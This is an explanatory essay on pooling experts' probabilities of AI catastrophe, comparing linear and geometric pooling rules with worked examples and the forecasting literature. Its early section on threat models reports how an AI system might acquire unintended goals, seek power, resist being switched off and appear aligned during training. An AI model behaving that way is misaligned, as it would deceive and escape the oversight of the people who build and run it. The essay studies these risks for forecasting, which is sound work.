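# Combining Probabilities of AI Catastrophe from Experts with Rival Threat Models

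## The problem: one question, several threat models, very different numbers

People who work on artificial intelligence often state the chance that it will cause a catastrophe as a single percentage, called p(doom). Their estimates range from zero to above 99%. A government deciding how much to spend on AI safety, or a foundation weighing AI against pandemics, would like one figure. To get it, they need a pooling rule, which is a function that combines several people's probabilities into one. Statisticians and philosophers have worked on such rules for decades. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, trace the simplest of them, the weighted average, to Stone in 1961 and perhaps as far back as Laplace. They also warn that pooling is no longer trivial once people disagree even mildly.

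The experts who estimate the probability of AI catastrophe disagree considerably about how the technology works and how societies adopt it. Each estimate is the conclusion of a longer argument about those questions.

### What a threat model is

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, defines a threat model as a systematic assessment of particular mechanisms by which AI might lead to catastrophe. Shah, in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, divides a threat model into a development model, which explains how people come to build a very powerful AI system, and a risk model, which explains how that system leads to catastrophe. Both definitions leave out people who expect no catastrophe, but these people also derive their low probabilities from a model, which explains why the mechanisms fail. For pooling, a threat model is therefore an account of how AI would cause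 a catastrophe, or of why it would not, from which someone derives a probability.

Loss of control is the account with the largest academic literature. In this account, training gives an AI system goals its developers did not intend, and nobody notices. Some sub-goals, such as staying switched on, help with nearly any goal, which researchers call instrumental convergence. A capable enough system therefore seeks power, and in Bales's summary it uses that power to cause human extinction or disempower humanity. Grey and Segerie (2025) argue in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that testing might not reveal the problem in time, because a system could appear aligned during training and show other priorities only after deployment, once it was capable of acting on them.

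Misuse requires no fault in the AI system, which may do exactly what its operator asks when the operator wants help with a weapon. Grey and Segerie worry that AI could let one motivated person do what used to take a team of experts and a lot of money. Bales describes a language model advising a group that could not otherwise have made a biological weapon, which then causes harm through a deliberate attack or a laboratory leak. States as well as terrorists could use AI for autonomous weapons or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The probability of this kind of catastrophe depends on how many people want mass death, what materials they can get and how fast defences improve. Making AI systems more obedient does little to lower it, because attackers want obedient systems.

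Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as normal technology* that AI is a powerful general-purpose technology that people can control, and that institutions will have time to adapt because AI's harms and benefits come from deployment, which is slow. They think nobody would trust consequential decisions to the system in the old thought experiment that is told to make paperclips and seizes the world's resources to do so. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would fail long before that point, and its maker would redesign it. They treat deception by AI systems as an engineering problem in which defenders can at least examine the system from the inside. They worry a good deal about inequality, surveillance and concentrated power, but regard catastrophic misalignment as by far the most speculative risk they discuss. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*,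 they add that keeping AI under control without aligning it does not seem particularly hard. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, attacks this thesis and five others in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

Misuse and loss of control are compatible pathways to catastrophe, since the same world can face both. Accounts are rivals when their central assumptions cannot all be true. For example, AI systems cannot both stay within the control of ordinary institutions and escape it. Narayanan and Kapoor see their own view and *AI 2027* as rivals in this sense. They consider each a coherent picture with its own causal story about technology and society, and they think mixing the two risks an inconsistent "hodgepodge". If they are wrong, they expect to be wrong "wholesale".

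### From zero to 99.9%

Grey and Segerie list public estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe that range from 0% (the investor Marc Andreessen) to 99.9% (the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy). Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, puts it below 0.01%. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives 10% to 25%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives more than 95%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) connects this spread to the threat models, with low estimates from people who see AI as a controllable tool and high ones from people who see it as an uncontrollable agent.

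Such lists look more exact than they are. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and another pioneer of neural networks, appears at 10% to 20% in Grey and Segerie's list and at about 50% in *The Economics of p(doom)*. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* gives no number for LeCun, only his remark that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The people on the lists may also be answering different questions. Their numbers are comparable only when they concern the same event, deadline and conditions.

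Forecasters define catastrophe in very different ways. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, means only human extinction. Bales follows the philosopher Toby Ord and counts any destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and a permanent dictatorship. Other forecasters ask about the death of at least 10% of the world's population. Extinction falls under both of the broader definitions, so a consistent forecaster cannot give it a higher probability than either. Those two overlap only partly, since AI systems could permanently disempower everyone while killing few people, and an engineered plague could kill a tenth of humanity and leave the rest free to rebuild. A forecaster can therefore consistently rate either one as more likely.

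A forecast's deadline can change when someone quotes it. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10% within the next decade. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes him correctly, but a few lines later it gives the forecast as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030". If the risk were exactly 10% over ten years and the same in every year, the chance of a catastrophe within the first four years would be $1 - 0.9^{0.4}$, or about 4%. Moving the deadline to 2030 while keeping the 10% more than doubles that chance.

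Conditions get lost in the same way. Bales assumes in his model that no single actor dominates the world, that change stays slow enough for humans to follow, and that AI agents with insatiable goals do not appear. A probability from this model would be the chance of catastrophe if those assumptions hold. Comparing it with an unconditional probability requires the probability that they hold and the risk if they don't. For example, if an expert puts the risk at 20% given superhuman AI by 2050, thinks such AI is 50% likely by then, and sees no risk without it, their unconditional probability is 10%.

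Some forecasts can be compared even though their events and deadlines differ. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project that uses AI systems as forecasters. These systems put the chance of AI killing about a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Hubinger's forecast is about AI killing everyone within a decade. Killing everyone includes killing a billion people, and his decade ends well before 2050, so the AI forecasters must also put his event below 5% to be consistent. He puts it above 10%, so they disagree at least twofold about the same event.

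### Different evidence, or different pictures of the world

Experts who answer the same question can differ for two reasons. They may share a picture of the world but have different evidence. For example, two biosecurity analysts might agree on every step between a chatbot's advice and an epidemic, and disagree only because one of them has watched novices try to follow the advice. Once they share what they know, their estimates should move closer together. Experts may also have different pictures of the world, in which case sharing evidence may do very little because they disagree about what it means.

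Narayanan and Kapoor give an example of uncertainty within a single model. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The uncertainty came from the measurements, and further measurements resolved it. They argue that catastrophic misalignment is similar in that the true risk may be zero and research might show this. Yet in the same essay they call expert consensus unlikely and doubt that evidence will settle the camps' differences. These claims can both hold if the camps disagree about what any given observation would show.

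When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, some readers moved towards the normal-technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor told them they had no reason to, because the argument is about slow adoption, so a weak model does not support it and a breakthrough would not undermine it. Someone whose threat model is that rising capability leads to self-improvement and then to loss of control would treat the same breakthrough as serious evidence.

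Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found signs of both kinds of disagreement. Beliefs came in bundles. Respondents who thought that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that humans could always turn them off and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, safety researchers averaged 1.29 on the statement that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, and academics averaged 2.93. That looks like different pictures of the world. But 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and the least concerned were also the least familiar with such ideas, which looks more like missing information. (It could also run the other way, with worried people reading more about what worries them.)

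The survey is weak evidence of how sharply experts are divided. About one in ten of the 1,090 people Field contacted replied, and only about ten were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme. Field also linked two beliefs whenever their correlation reached 0.25, a threshold that a smooth spectrum of opinion could meet as easily as two separate camps could. Still, a panel on AI risk will probably contain both kinds of disagreement, and the percentages alone do not show how much of each there is.

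### Odds, log-odds and a panel of three

A probability $p$ is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly someone expects an event. The odds are $p/(1-p)$, the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 5% gives odds of 0.05/0.95, or 1 to 19. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero at a probability of 50%, negative below it and positive above it.

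Probabilities, odds and log-odds carry the same information but space it differently. Yampolskiy's estimate appears as 99% in Field's paper, 99.9% in Grey and Segerie's and 99.99% in the Axios article. These figures differ by less than one percentage point, but the odds are 99, 999 and 9,999 to 1, and the log-odds are 4.6, 6.9 and 9.2. Log-odds also spread out probabilities near zero, where most of the sceptics' estimates are.

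Suppose a panel of three experts estimates the probability that AI will cause the extinction or permanent disempowerment of humanity by 2100. The first regards AI as a controllable technology and says 0.1%. The second expects AI systems to obey their operators but fears what the operators will do, and says 5%. The third expects humans to lose control of AI and says 50%. These figures are invented, but real experts' estimates span a wider range.

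| Panel member's picture | Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable technology | 0.1% | 1/999 ≈ 0.001001 | −6.907 |
| Misuse or conflict | 5% | 1/19 ≈ 0.05263 | −2.944 |
| Loss of control | 50% | 1 | 0 |

Most pooling rules give each person $i$ a non-negative weight $w_i$, which expresses how much that person counts. The weights sum to 1, so equal weights give each of the three members 1/3.

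The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic mean of the probabilities:

$$p_{\text{lin}} = \sum_i w_i\,p_i = \frac{0.001 + 0.05 + 0.5}{3} = \frac{0.551}{3} \approx 0.184$$

That is 18.4%. The median, which is simply the middle answer, is 5%.

The geometric pool takes the weighted geometric mean of the odds and turns the result back into a probability:

$$o = \prod_i \left(\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{w_i}, \qquad p_{\text{geo}} = \frac{o}{1+o}$$

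For the panel, the product of the odds is 0.001001 × 0.05263 × 1 ≈ 0.00005268. Its cube root is about 0.0375, and 0.0375/1.0375 ≈ 0.036, or 3.6%. The log-odds give the same answer by plain averaging: (−6.907 − 2.944 + 0)/3 ≈ −3.284, and $e^{-3.284}$ ≈ 0.0375. (The multiplicative pool, a relative of this rule, multiplies the odds without taking the root.)

The geometric pool can also be extended to questions with more than two possible outcomes. This version takes the weighted geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome, then rescales the means so that they sum to 1. With two outcomes, it gives the same figure as above. The geometric means are 0.0292 for catastrophe and 0.7800 for no catastrophe, and 0.0292/(0.0292 + 0.7800) is 3.6%.

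Averaging the same three answers gives 18.4% on the probability scale and 3.6% on the log-odds scale, a fivefold difference. The results differ because the answers are asymmetrical. On the probability scale, the 50% answer is far from the other two, which are less than five points apart, and pulls the average up. On the log-odds scale, the 0.1% answer is the outlier and pulls the average down. When the answers are symmetrical, as with Dietrich and List's three climate experts, who say 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, both methods give exactly 0.5.

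Adjusting the weights changes the pooled probability much less. If the 5% member counts twice as much as each of the others, the linear pool falls to 15.0% and the geometric pool rises to 3.9%.

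## Linear pooling: averaging over models when only one can be right

Averaging the invented panel's probabilities gave 18.4%, and averaging their log-odds gave 3.6%. The 18.4% is correct if exactly one of the three panel members has the right picture of AI and each is equally likely to be that member.

### Where the average comes from

Suppose a bag holds three bent coins, which land heads 0.1%, 5% and 50% of the time. Someone draws a coin without looking, tosses it once and puts it back. Over 3,000 rounds, each coin is drawn about 1,000 times, and the three produce about 1, 50 and 500 heads. The total is about 551 heads, or 18.4% of tosses. Someone who relied on the geometric pool would expect only about 108.

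The same reasoning works for threat models. Let $M_1, \dots, M_n$ be the models, exactly one of which is right, and let $C$ be a catastrophe. The law of total probability then gives:

$$P(C) = \sum_i P(M_i)\,P(C \mid M_i) = \sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

This is the linear pool. The weight $w_i$ is now the probability that model $i$ is right, and $p_i$ is the probability of catastrophe if it is.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) derives the average in the same way, using a hidden variable that selects which case applies. It contrasts this with two reports that contain separate evidence about a single case. If reports of 30% and 80% describe two equally likely cases, the combined probability is 55%. But if two people started at 50% and independent evidence moved one to 30% and the other to 80%, the combined probability is 63%, because their odds multiply. The reports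 are the same in both situations, so the right rule depends on where they came from.

A commenter on *Dissolving AI Risk*, a post about uncertainty in AI risk estimates, used coins to argue against geometric averaging. In the example, a fair coin decides whether a second coin lands heads 99% or 1% of the time. The second coin's chance of heads is 50%, but the geometric mean of the two probabilities is 9.9% for both heads and tails. This is a good objection to taking the geometric mean of raw probabilities, but it doesn't affect the geometric pool, which takes the geometric mean of odds and gives 50% here.

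### Mennen's case for averaging

In *Average probabilities, not log odds*, Mennen imagines that one expert gives well-calibrated probabilities based on everything known, the others add nothing useful, and nobody can tell which expert is the good one. Averaging the experts' probabilities is right in that case. Mennen thinks it is also a better general rule of thumb than averaging log odds, partly because it keeps answers to related questions consistent.

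Suppose exactly one of three events A, B and C will happen. Each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. Averaging gives every event one third. The geometric pool, applied to each event separately, gives every event about 32.5%. These probabilities add up to about 97%, even though one of the events must happen.

The geometric pool for several outcomes rescales the three figures to one third each so that they sum to 100%. Mennen objects that the probability of A then depends on what else the experts were asked. It is 32.5% if the question is only about A and 33.3% if it also separates B from C. Suppose A is human extinction, B is permanent disempowerment without extinction, and C is neither. The pooled probability of extinction would then change if a survey listed disempowerment as a separate outcome, even though no expert had changed their mind about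 extinction.

Critics of averaging say that it wastes the information in very low estimates. Averaging 10% with either 0.1% or one in a trillion gives about 5%, yet they think someone who says one in a trillion must have a strong reason. Mennen answers that a tiny probability can also come from knowing nothing. Suppose two people estimate the chance that 20 coin tosses will produce one particular sequence of heads and tails. Someone who knows nothing special about the coin will say about one in a million, so a person who says 10% must have remarkable information. Likewise, a forecaster might give AI takeover a tiny probability after finding a flaw in the mechanism, or only because it sounds like one strange story among millions.

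Mennen accepts that averaging sometimes fails. Suppose two experts both start at 50%, gather independent evidence and both arrive at 25%. Each has found evidence that favours "no" by 3 to 1, so their combined evidence favours it by 9 to 1, and the right answer is 10%. Averaging gives 25%. If both had instead started at 10% and risen to 25%, the right answer would be 50%. These experts share a model of the world but have different evidence, so there are no rival models to average over.

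### Do AI threat models fit?

The derivation requires mutually exclusive models, but many accounts of AI catastrophe are compatible with one another. Suppose someone puts the risk from misuse at 5% and the risk from loss of control at 50%, and treats the two as independent. The total risk is $1 - 0.95 \times 0.5$, or 52.5%. Averaging the two numbers would give 27.5%, which is less than the risk from loss of control alone. Each model in a linear pool must therefore cover every pathway to catastrophe.

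The list of models must also be complete, which is hard to ensure for a technology that people are still inventing. Suppose a reader of the panel's estimates thinks there is a 20% chance that all three members' models are wrong. The three known models then contribute 0.8 × 18.4%, or 14.7%. Unknown models could add between 0 and 20 percentage points, so the total lies between 14.7% and 34.7%. Keeping the original 18.4% means assuming that the average probability of catastrophe under the unknown models is also 18.4%.

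Finally, each report must be the probability of catastrophe given the expert's model. Published estimates probably break this condition more often than the others. A careful expert asked for a p(doom) gives an overall probability, which already allows for the chance that their favourite model is wrong. Amodei's 10% to 25% looks like an estimate of this kind. Yampolskiy's 99.9% leaves almost no room for other models, so it is either the probability given one model or the overall view of someone nearly certain of that model.

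Hedging can change the pooled result a lot. Suppose two experts agree that the risk is 0.1% if AI stays controllable and 80% if it does not. The more sceptical expert thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will not stay controllable, so reports 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 0.1%, or 4.1%. The more worried expert puts that chance at 60% and reports 48.0%. The average of their reports is 26.1%. But a minister who finds the two scenarios equally likely should average 0.1% and 80%, which gives 40.1%.

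The 26.1% does have a meaning. If expert $j$ gives model $i$ a probability of $c_{ji}$, and all $m$ experts agree on the risk $p_i$ within each model, the average of their reports is:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_j \sum_i c_{ji}\,p_i = \sum_i \left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_j c_{ji}\right) p_i$$

So averaging hedged reports is still averaging over models, with each model weighted by the experts' average confidence in it. In the example, their average confidence in the uncontrollable picture is 32.5%. A minister who uses the 26.1% figure has adopted that weight, probably without knowing it.

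Some people who generally prefer the geometric pool use the average when each expert reasons from a single model, and keep the geometric pool for experts who have weighed many models before answering. The derivation justifies averaging in the first case but not the geometric pool in the second, because averaging is coherent there too. The geometric pool therefore needs separate support from how it handles evidence and how well it has scored on past questions.

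### Counting experts and counting models

Suppose nine experts share a model on which AI stays controllable, and each puts the risk at 1%. A tenth expert expects humans to lose control and puts it at 50%. Weighting each expert equally gives 5.9%, while weighting each model equally gives 25.5%. If nine experts had said 50% and one had said 1%, equal weights per expert would give 45.1%, while equal weights per model would still give 25.5%.

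The derivation requires the probability that each model is right, and the number of people who hold a model may be weak evidence of that. Nine researchers who learned the same argument from the same teacher together contribute roughly one argument. Head counts also depend on who receives and answers the survey. Only about ten of Field's 111 respondents were safety researchers, so a plain average would give that group about 9% of the weight.

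Giving each model equal weight makes the result depend on how the analyst counts models. If the analyst splits the loss-of-control model into a fast version and a slow version, each with a risk of 50%, the average rises from 25.5% to 33.7%, even though nothing about AI has changed. A more defensible method is to set the weight of each broad model first and then divide it among that model's variants.

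Experts who share a model may still disagree about the risk it implies. Because they disagree about evidence or about steps within the model, the linear pool may be the wrong rule for combining their reports. An analyst can first combine the reports within each model, using a rule that suits the disagreement, and then average across models.

### Where weights could come from

The choice of weights can matter more than anything else when pooling estimates of AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a Forecasting Research Institute project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all experts in the field, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The sceptical group, mainly "superforecasters" with strong records on other questions, gave 0.12%. Equal weights give a pooled probability of 10.1%. Giving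 the concerned group a tenth of the weight lowers it to 2.1%, and giving them nine tenths raises it to 18.0%. The sceptics' number is so small that the result is roughly 20% multiplied by the concerned group's weight.

Nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes, so weights can't be based on one. One substitute is to weight people by how well they predict what other forecasters will say. In an earlier tournament on existential risks, summarised in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the participants who were best at this gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. Weighting by this skill would therefore lower the pooled estimate. But someone could be good at predicting other forecasters and still be wrong about AI.

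Another method is to ask the experts related questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well, as the risk analyst Roger Cooke and his colleagues do. *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment*, from Resources, presents a comparison across 62 studies in which these weights did better than equal weights. The comparison set the weights using some of the questions and scored them on the rest, so a good fit to answers already seen was not enough to score well.

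*Methods for Estimating Uncertainty* (US Climate Change Science Program, public review draft, 2008) notes that some decision scientists doubt it is wise to weight experts by their scores on test questions, and that Cooke's group had worked on rather well-defined topics. For AI, test questions that bear on the dispute are hard to find. An expert could predict next year's benchmark scores very accurately and still be wrong about whether a highly capable system would seek power. Questions about how fast companies adopt AI would be more useful for judging the normal-technology view, which depends on slow adoption.

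Experts can also judge the models directly. Morgan's *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* describes how John Evans and colleagues did this for the cancer risk from low doses of formaldehyde. Scientists disagreed about how the body processes the chemical and how it causes harm. Evans's team built probability trees in which health experts judged how likely each biological model was to be correct. In a similar study of AI, every panel member would judge how likely each threat model is to be correct and, separately, how likely catastrophe is if that model is correct. Their answers would supply the inputs the derivation needs and undo the hedging.

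Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) discuss a philosophical defence of equal weights in *Opinion Pooling*, using an example by David Christensen. Friends are splitting a restaurant bill. One works out that each person owes $43, and another gets $45. Christensen argues that if the two are equally good at arithmetic and have seen the same bill, each should give the two answers equal credence. He adds that neither may dismiss the other by relying on the reasoning in dispute.

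AI experts rarely match that description, since they differ in what they have read and what they are good at. Christensen's restriction is also hard to follow when choosing between threat models. Someone who gives the loss-of-control model a weight of 1% because its arguments seem weak is relying on their own side of the dispute. In his later view, which Elkin and Pettigrew also describe, Thomas Kelly holds that the right response to disagreement depends on all the evidence, including the original evidence about the question. This view fits the linear pool better, because judging how likely a threat model is to be right involves judging AI as well as the people who believe the model.

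### High outliers and underconfidence

A linear pool cannot fall below any one member's weight multiplied by that member's probability. If one of ten equally weighted experts says 50%, the result is at least 5%, whatever the other nine say. If those nine all cut their estimates from 1% to one in a million, the pool would fall only from 5.9% to 5.0%. In the panel of three, the member who says 50% accounts for 16.7 of the pool's 18.4 percentage points.

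A commenter on Mennen's essay used a lottery to show how badly averaging can go wrong. Nine people say that a ticket has a one in 100 million chance of winning, and a tenth says one in ten. The average is about one in 100, which would make cheap tickets a very good investment. A reply in the same discussion gave an example with the same ten numbers in which the outlier is right. Ten people estimate the chance that they will catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence within a year. Nine look only at the length of the sequence and say about one in 100 million. The tenth looks the sequence up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says one in ten.

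The floor is therefore a fault when the weight behind it comes from a head count. In the lottery example, anyone who knows the rules would give the tenth person's model almost no weight. But if a model does have a 10% chance of being right and implies a 50% risk, the total risk is at least 5%. Confident sceptics who think 5% is too high have to dispute the 10%.

Mennen points out that averaging probabilities also limits how far a careless or dishonest source can move the result. If 100 people have equal weights, one of them can move the average by at most one percentage point. Averaging log-odds has no such limit, because log-odds are unbounded.

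The linear pool's other fault is that it is underconfident even when every forecaster is calibrated. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, showed that a weighted average of distinct, calibrated forecasts is never calibrated if at least two of them have some weight. For example, suppose an event happens half the time, and two forecasters with independent evidence always say either 80% or 20%. Both are calibrated, so whenever the first says 80%, the event happens 80% of the time, and the same is true of the second. When both say 80%, the average is also 80%, but the event happens 94% of the time, because each has evidence that the other lacks.

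A short proof for two forecasters shows why this happens in general. Let $Y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and let $p = w p_1 + (1-w) p_2$ be the pool. Write $E$ for the average over many questions. Calibration means that $E[Y p_1] = E[p_1^2]$, and likewise for $p_2$. Substituting these and expanding $p^2$ gives:

$$E[(Y - p)\,p] = w(1-w)\,E[(p_1 - p_2)^2]$$

The right-hand side is positive whenever both forecasters have some weight and they sometimes disagree. A calibrated pool would make the left-hand side zero. Since the errors $Y - p$ average zero overall, a positive value means the errors tend to be positive when the pool is high and negative when it is low. Events therefore tend to happen more often than the pool's high forecasts imply and less often than its low forecasts imply.

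Ranjan and Gneiting correct this by passing the average through a curve based on the beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. Fitting the curve requires past forecasts with known outcomes, which don't exist for AI catastrophe. It is also unclear how far the theorem applies to rival threat models, because it assumes that all the experts are calibrated, whereas the linear pool is derived for experts of whom only one has the right model. Even on ordinary questions, many experts are overconfident. Morgan summarises 21 studies, covering more than 10,000 questions, in which people's ranges for unknown quantities were consistently too narrow. Averaging such people's forecasts may correct some of their overconfidence.

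### The case against combining at all

Morgan, who has surveyed climate experts for decades, generally prefers to show the range of their judgments without combining them. He argues that when experts use very different models of the science, the combined distribution may not represent anyone's judgment. In the restaurant example, giving equal credence to $43 and $45 is sensible, but neither friend thinks that each person owes $44. Similarly, nobody on the AI panel believes the probability of catastrophe is 18.4%.

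CCSP's draft gives a related reason. Choosing experts is unlike drawing a random sample to estimate a true value, because one outlier may be right about the physical world and everyone else wrong. It is therefore often best to work out what each expert's view implies, so that decision-makers can see whether the differences matter. The draft credits this advice partly to Keith (1996), in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*

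These objections are strong against a plain average of experts, but weaker against a pool whose weights someone has chosen and defended. A minister who gives each of the panel's three models a one-third chance of being right does put the risk at 18.4%, even though no expert does. But publishing only that number leaves out the fact that the risk is probably either far below 18.4% or far above it.

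Morgan warns most firmly against using combined judgments in a non-linear calculation, such as turning an annual risk into a risk over ten years. Suppose one model implies a 10% chance of catastrophe each year and another implies 0.1%, and the two are equally likely to be right. Over ten years, the first gives a 65.1% risk and the second gives 1.0%, so the correct average is 33.1%. Averaging the annual risks first gives 5.05% a year, which compounds to 40.4%. This is too high because it keeps the annual risk constant, when each year without a catastrophe should shift weight towards the model that implies less risk.

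## Geometric pooling: averaging the log-odds

The linear pool is correct when exactly one expert has the right model. The geometric pool, which gave 3.6% for the invented panel, suits experts who all have some evidence about the same question.

### An average of evidence

Bayes' theorem takes a simple form in odds. Someone who sees evidence $E$ multiplies their prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing $E$ if the catastrophe $C$ will happen divided by the probability of seeing it if it won't. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

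$$\ln\frac{P(C\mid E)}{P(\neg C\mid E)} = \ln\frac{P(C)}{P(\neg C)} + \ln\frac{P(E\mid C)}{P(E\mid \neg C)}$$

The last term measures the strength of the evidence. If several experts start from the same prior and each sees something different, averaging their log-odds keeps the prior and averages the last term. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, describes the result as the opinion of a hypothetical expert whose evidence was as strong as the average of everyone's. (The rule also has a formal advantage, external Bayesianity: updating on shared evidence before or after pooling gives the same answer.)

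Suppose all three panel members started at 5%. The one who still says 5% has seen no evidence that changes the estimate. The sceptic, who fell to 0.1%, has seen evidence that is about 53 times more likely if there will be no catastrophe than if there will be one. The member who rose to 50% has seen evidence that is 19 times more likely if there will be a catastrophe. Because the sceptic's evidence is stronger, averaging the log-odds slightly lowers the estimate, from 5% to 3.6%.

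Neyman illustrates the geometric pool's advantage over the linear pool with a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing, gives that bed 0.04% and splits the rest equally between the other two. Another looks under the second bed and does the same. The monster is almost certainly under the third bed, and the geometric pool gives that bed 94.6%. The linear pool gives it 49.98%, the same probability each expert gave it alone.

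Neyman argues that whether to add or average experts' evidence depends on whether they saw the same thing. Suppose a coin's chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Someone who sees one toss land heads should give the next toss a two-thirds chance of heads. If two experts saw that same toss, the right pooled answer is two thirds. If they each saw a different toss land heads, the right answer is three quarters, but the geometric and linear pools both still give two thirds.

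Likewise, if the panel members' evidence were independent, the correct pooled probability with a 5% prior would be 1.9%. That calculation adds the evidence but counts the prior only once. As *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) notes, each report already contains the prior, so summing the log-odds counts it repeatedly.

### When the average is exactly right

Tammet and colleagues work out when the geometric pool gives exactly the correct probability. One case is when the experts all rely on the same evidence. If they also interpret it the same way, they give the same probability, and the pool returns it. The linear pool and the median return it too, so this case gives no reason to prefer averaging log-odds.

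The pool is also exact when experts with independent evidence exaggerate by the right amount. Suppose two experts start at 50%, and each has evidence that justifies odds of 4 to 1 but reports 16 to 1, which doubles the log-odds. The correct combined odds are 4 × 4, or 16 to 1, and averaging the inflated log-odds also gives 16 to 1. The exaggeration required grows with the number of experts. Three would each have to report 64 to 1, and ten would each have to report more than a million to one. Many experts are overconfident, but there is no reason for their overconfidence to grow with the size of the panel.

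Most experts have some evidence in common and some that is private. AI researchers, for example, read many of the same papers but also run their own experiments. Tammet and colleagues simulated two sources that each had one shared and one private observation. No fixed multiple of the log-odds gave the right answer every time, because the right adjustment depended on what the sources had observed.

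A commenter on Mennen's essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* proposed a more natural case. Suppose each expert reports the correct log-odds plus random noise, which is as likely to push the report up as down. For example, if the correct probability is 1% and each expert's odds are either ten times too high or ten times too low, about half the experts say 9.2% and the other half say 0.1%. As the panel grows, the noise cancels on the log-odds scale and the geometric pool approaches 1%, while the linear pool approaches 4.6%.

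Mennen replied that this fails for small panels. If a single expert reports 1%, the geometric pool is also 1%. But someone who knows only that report should think the correct figure is equally likely to be 0.1% or 9.2%, and so should put the chance of the event at 4.6%. The commenter accepted this and kept only the claim about large panels. Even that claim requires the noise to be independent, which is unlikely when many panel members share a threat model.

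The formulas for the two pools reflect these different pictures. Let $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, be the extra loss someone should expect on a logarithmic score from forecasting $q$ instead of the true probability $p$. As *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) sets out, the linear pool is the $q$ that minimises $\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,q)$, and the geometric pool is the $q$ that minimises $\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_i)$. The linear formula treats each expert's probability in turn as the true one and measures the pool's expected extra loss, while the geometric formula treats the pool's probability as true and measures each expert's.

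The geometric pool also has a guarantee that requires no assumptions about where the reports came from. Suppose we score a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. According to *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), the geometric pool has the largest guaranteed improvement on this score over trusting an expert chosen at random. For the panel, the improvement is 0.21 whether or not a catastrophe happens. The linear pool improves the score by 1.84 if a catastrophe happens but by only 0.05 if it doesn't. This is a good reason to use the geometric pool for someone who wants to limit their worst result, but it doesn't make 3.6% more likely to be correct.

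### Pooling samples

In the remaining exact case, the samples are of equal size. Pettigrew and Weisberg study this case in detail in *Geometric Pooling*. Two people start with the same beliefs about how often a coin lands heads, and each tosses it 100 times. One sees 70 heads and the other sees 30. They then pool their resulting probability distributions over the coin's possible biases.

Together they have seen 100 heads in 200 tosses, so the right distribution has a single peak at 50%. The linear pool has two peaks, near 30% and 70%. The geometric pool has one peak at 50%, but it is too wide because it is the distribution for 50 heads in only 100 tosses.

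The geometric pool understates the evidence, but it keeps the proportion of heads right however often the two people pool. Multiplying the distributions without taking a root uses all 200 tosses, but it counts them again each time they pool. Suppose they pool after each toss, and one of them sees heads then tails while the other sees tails twice. Multiplying leaves them with beliefs that fit two heads in six tosses, when they saw one head in four. AI experts read one another's estimates and may revise their own in response, so their published numbers may already be partly pooled, which is a reason to average their log-odds rather than add them.

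But this argument is about distributions over a coin's bias, while a p(doom) is a single probability for a single event. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that, for equal samples and a common class of priors, geometrically pooling the distributions gives a prediction for the next toss that is the arithmetic mean of the two original predictions. The argument therefore supports the linear pool for the kind of number that AI experts publish.

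For example, suppose two inspectors each test 998 devices from the same production line, starting with no idea of the failure rate. One finds no failures and gives the next device a 0.1% chance of failing. The other finds 499 failures and says 50%. All 1,996 tests together imply a chance of 25%. The linear pool of the two reports gives 25%, while the geometric pool gives 3%. (Results this different would make most people doubt that the devices came from the same line, just as experts with rival threat models doubt one another's starting assumptions.)

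### How much a very low report counts

The choice between the pools hardly matters when the reports are moderate. Tammet and colleagues simulated cases in which the linear pool was exactly right, and using the geometric pool instead worsened the logarithmic score by only 0.002 bits per question. But if 18.4% is the right probability for the AI panel, forecasting 3.6% worsens the expected score by about 0.24 bits, more than a hundred times as much.

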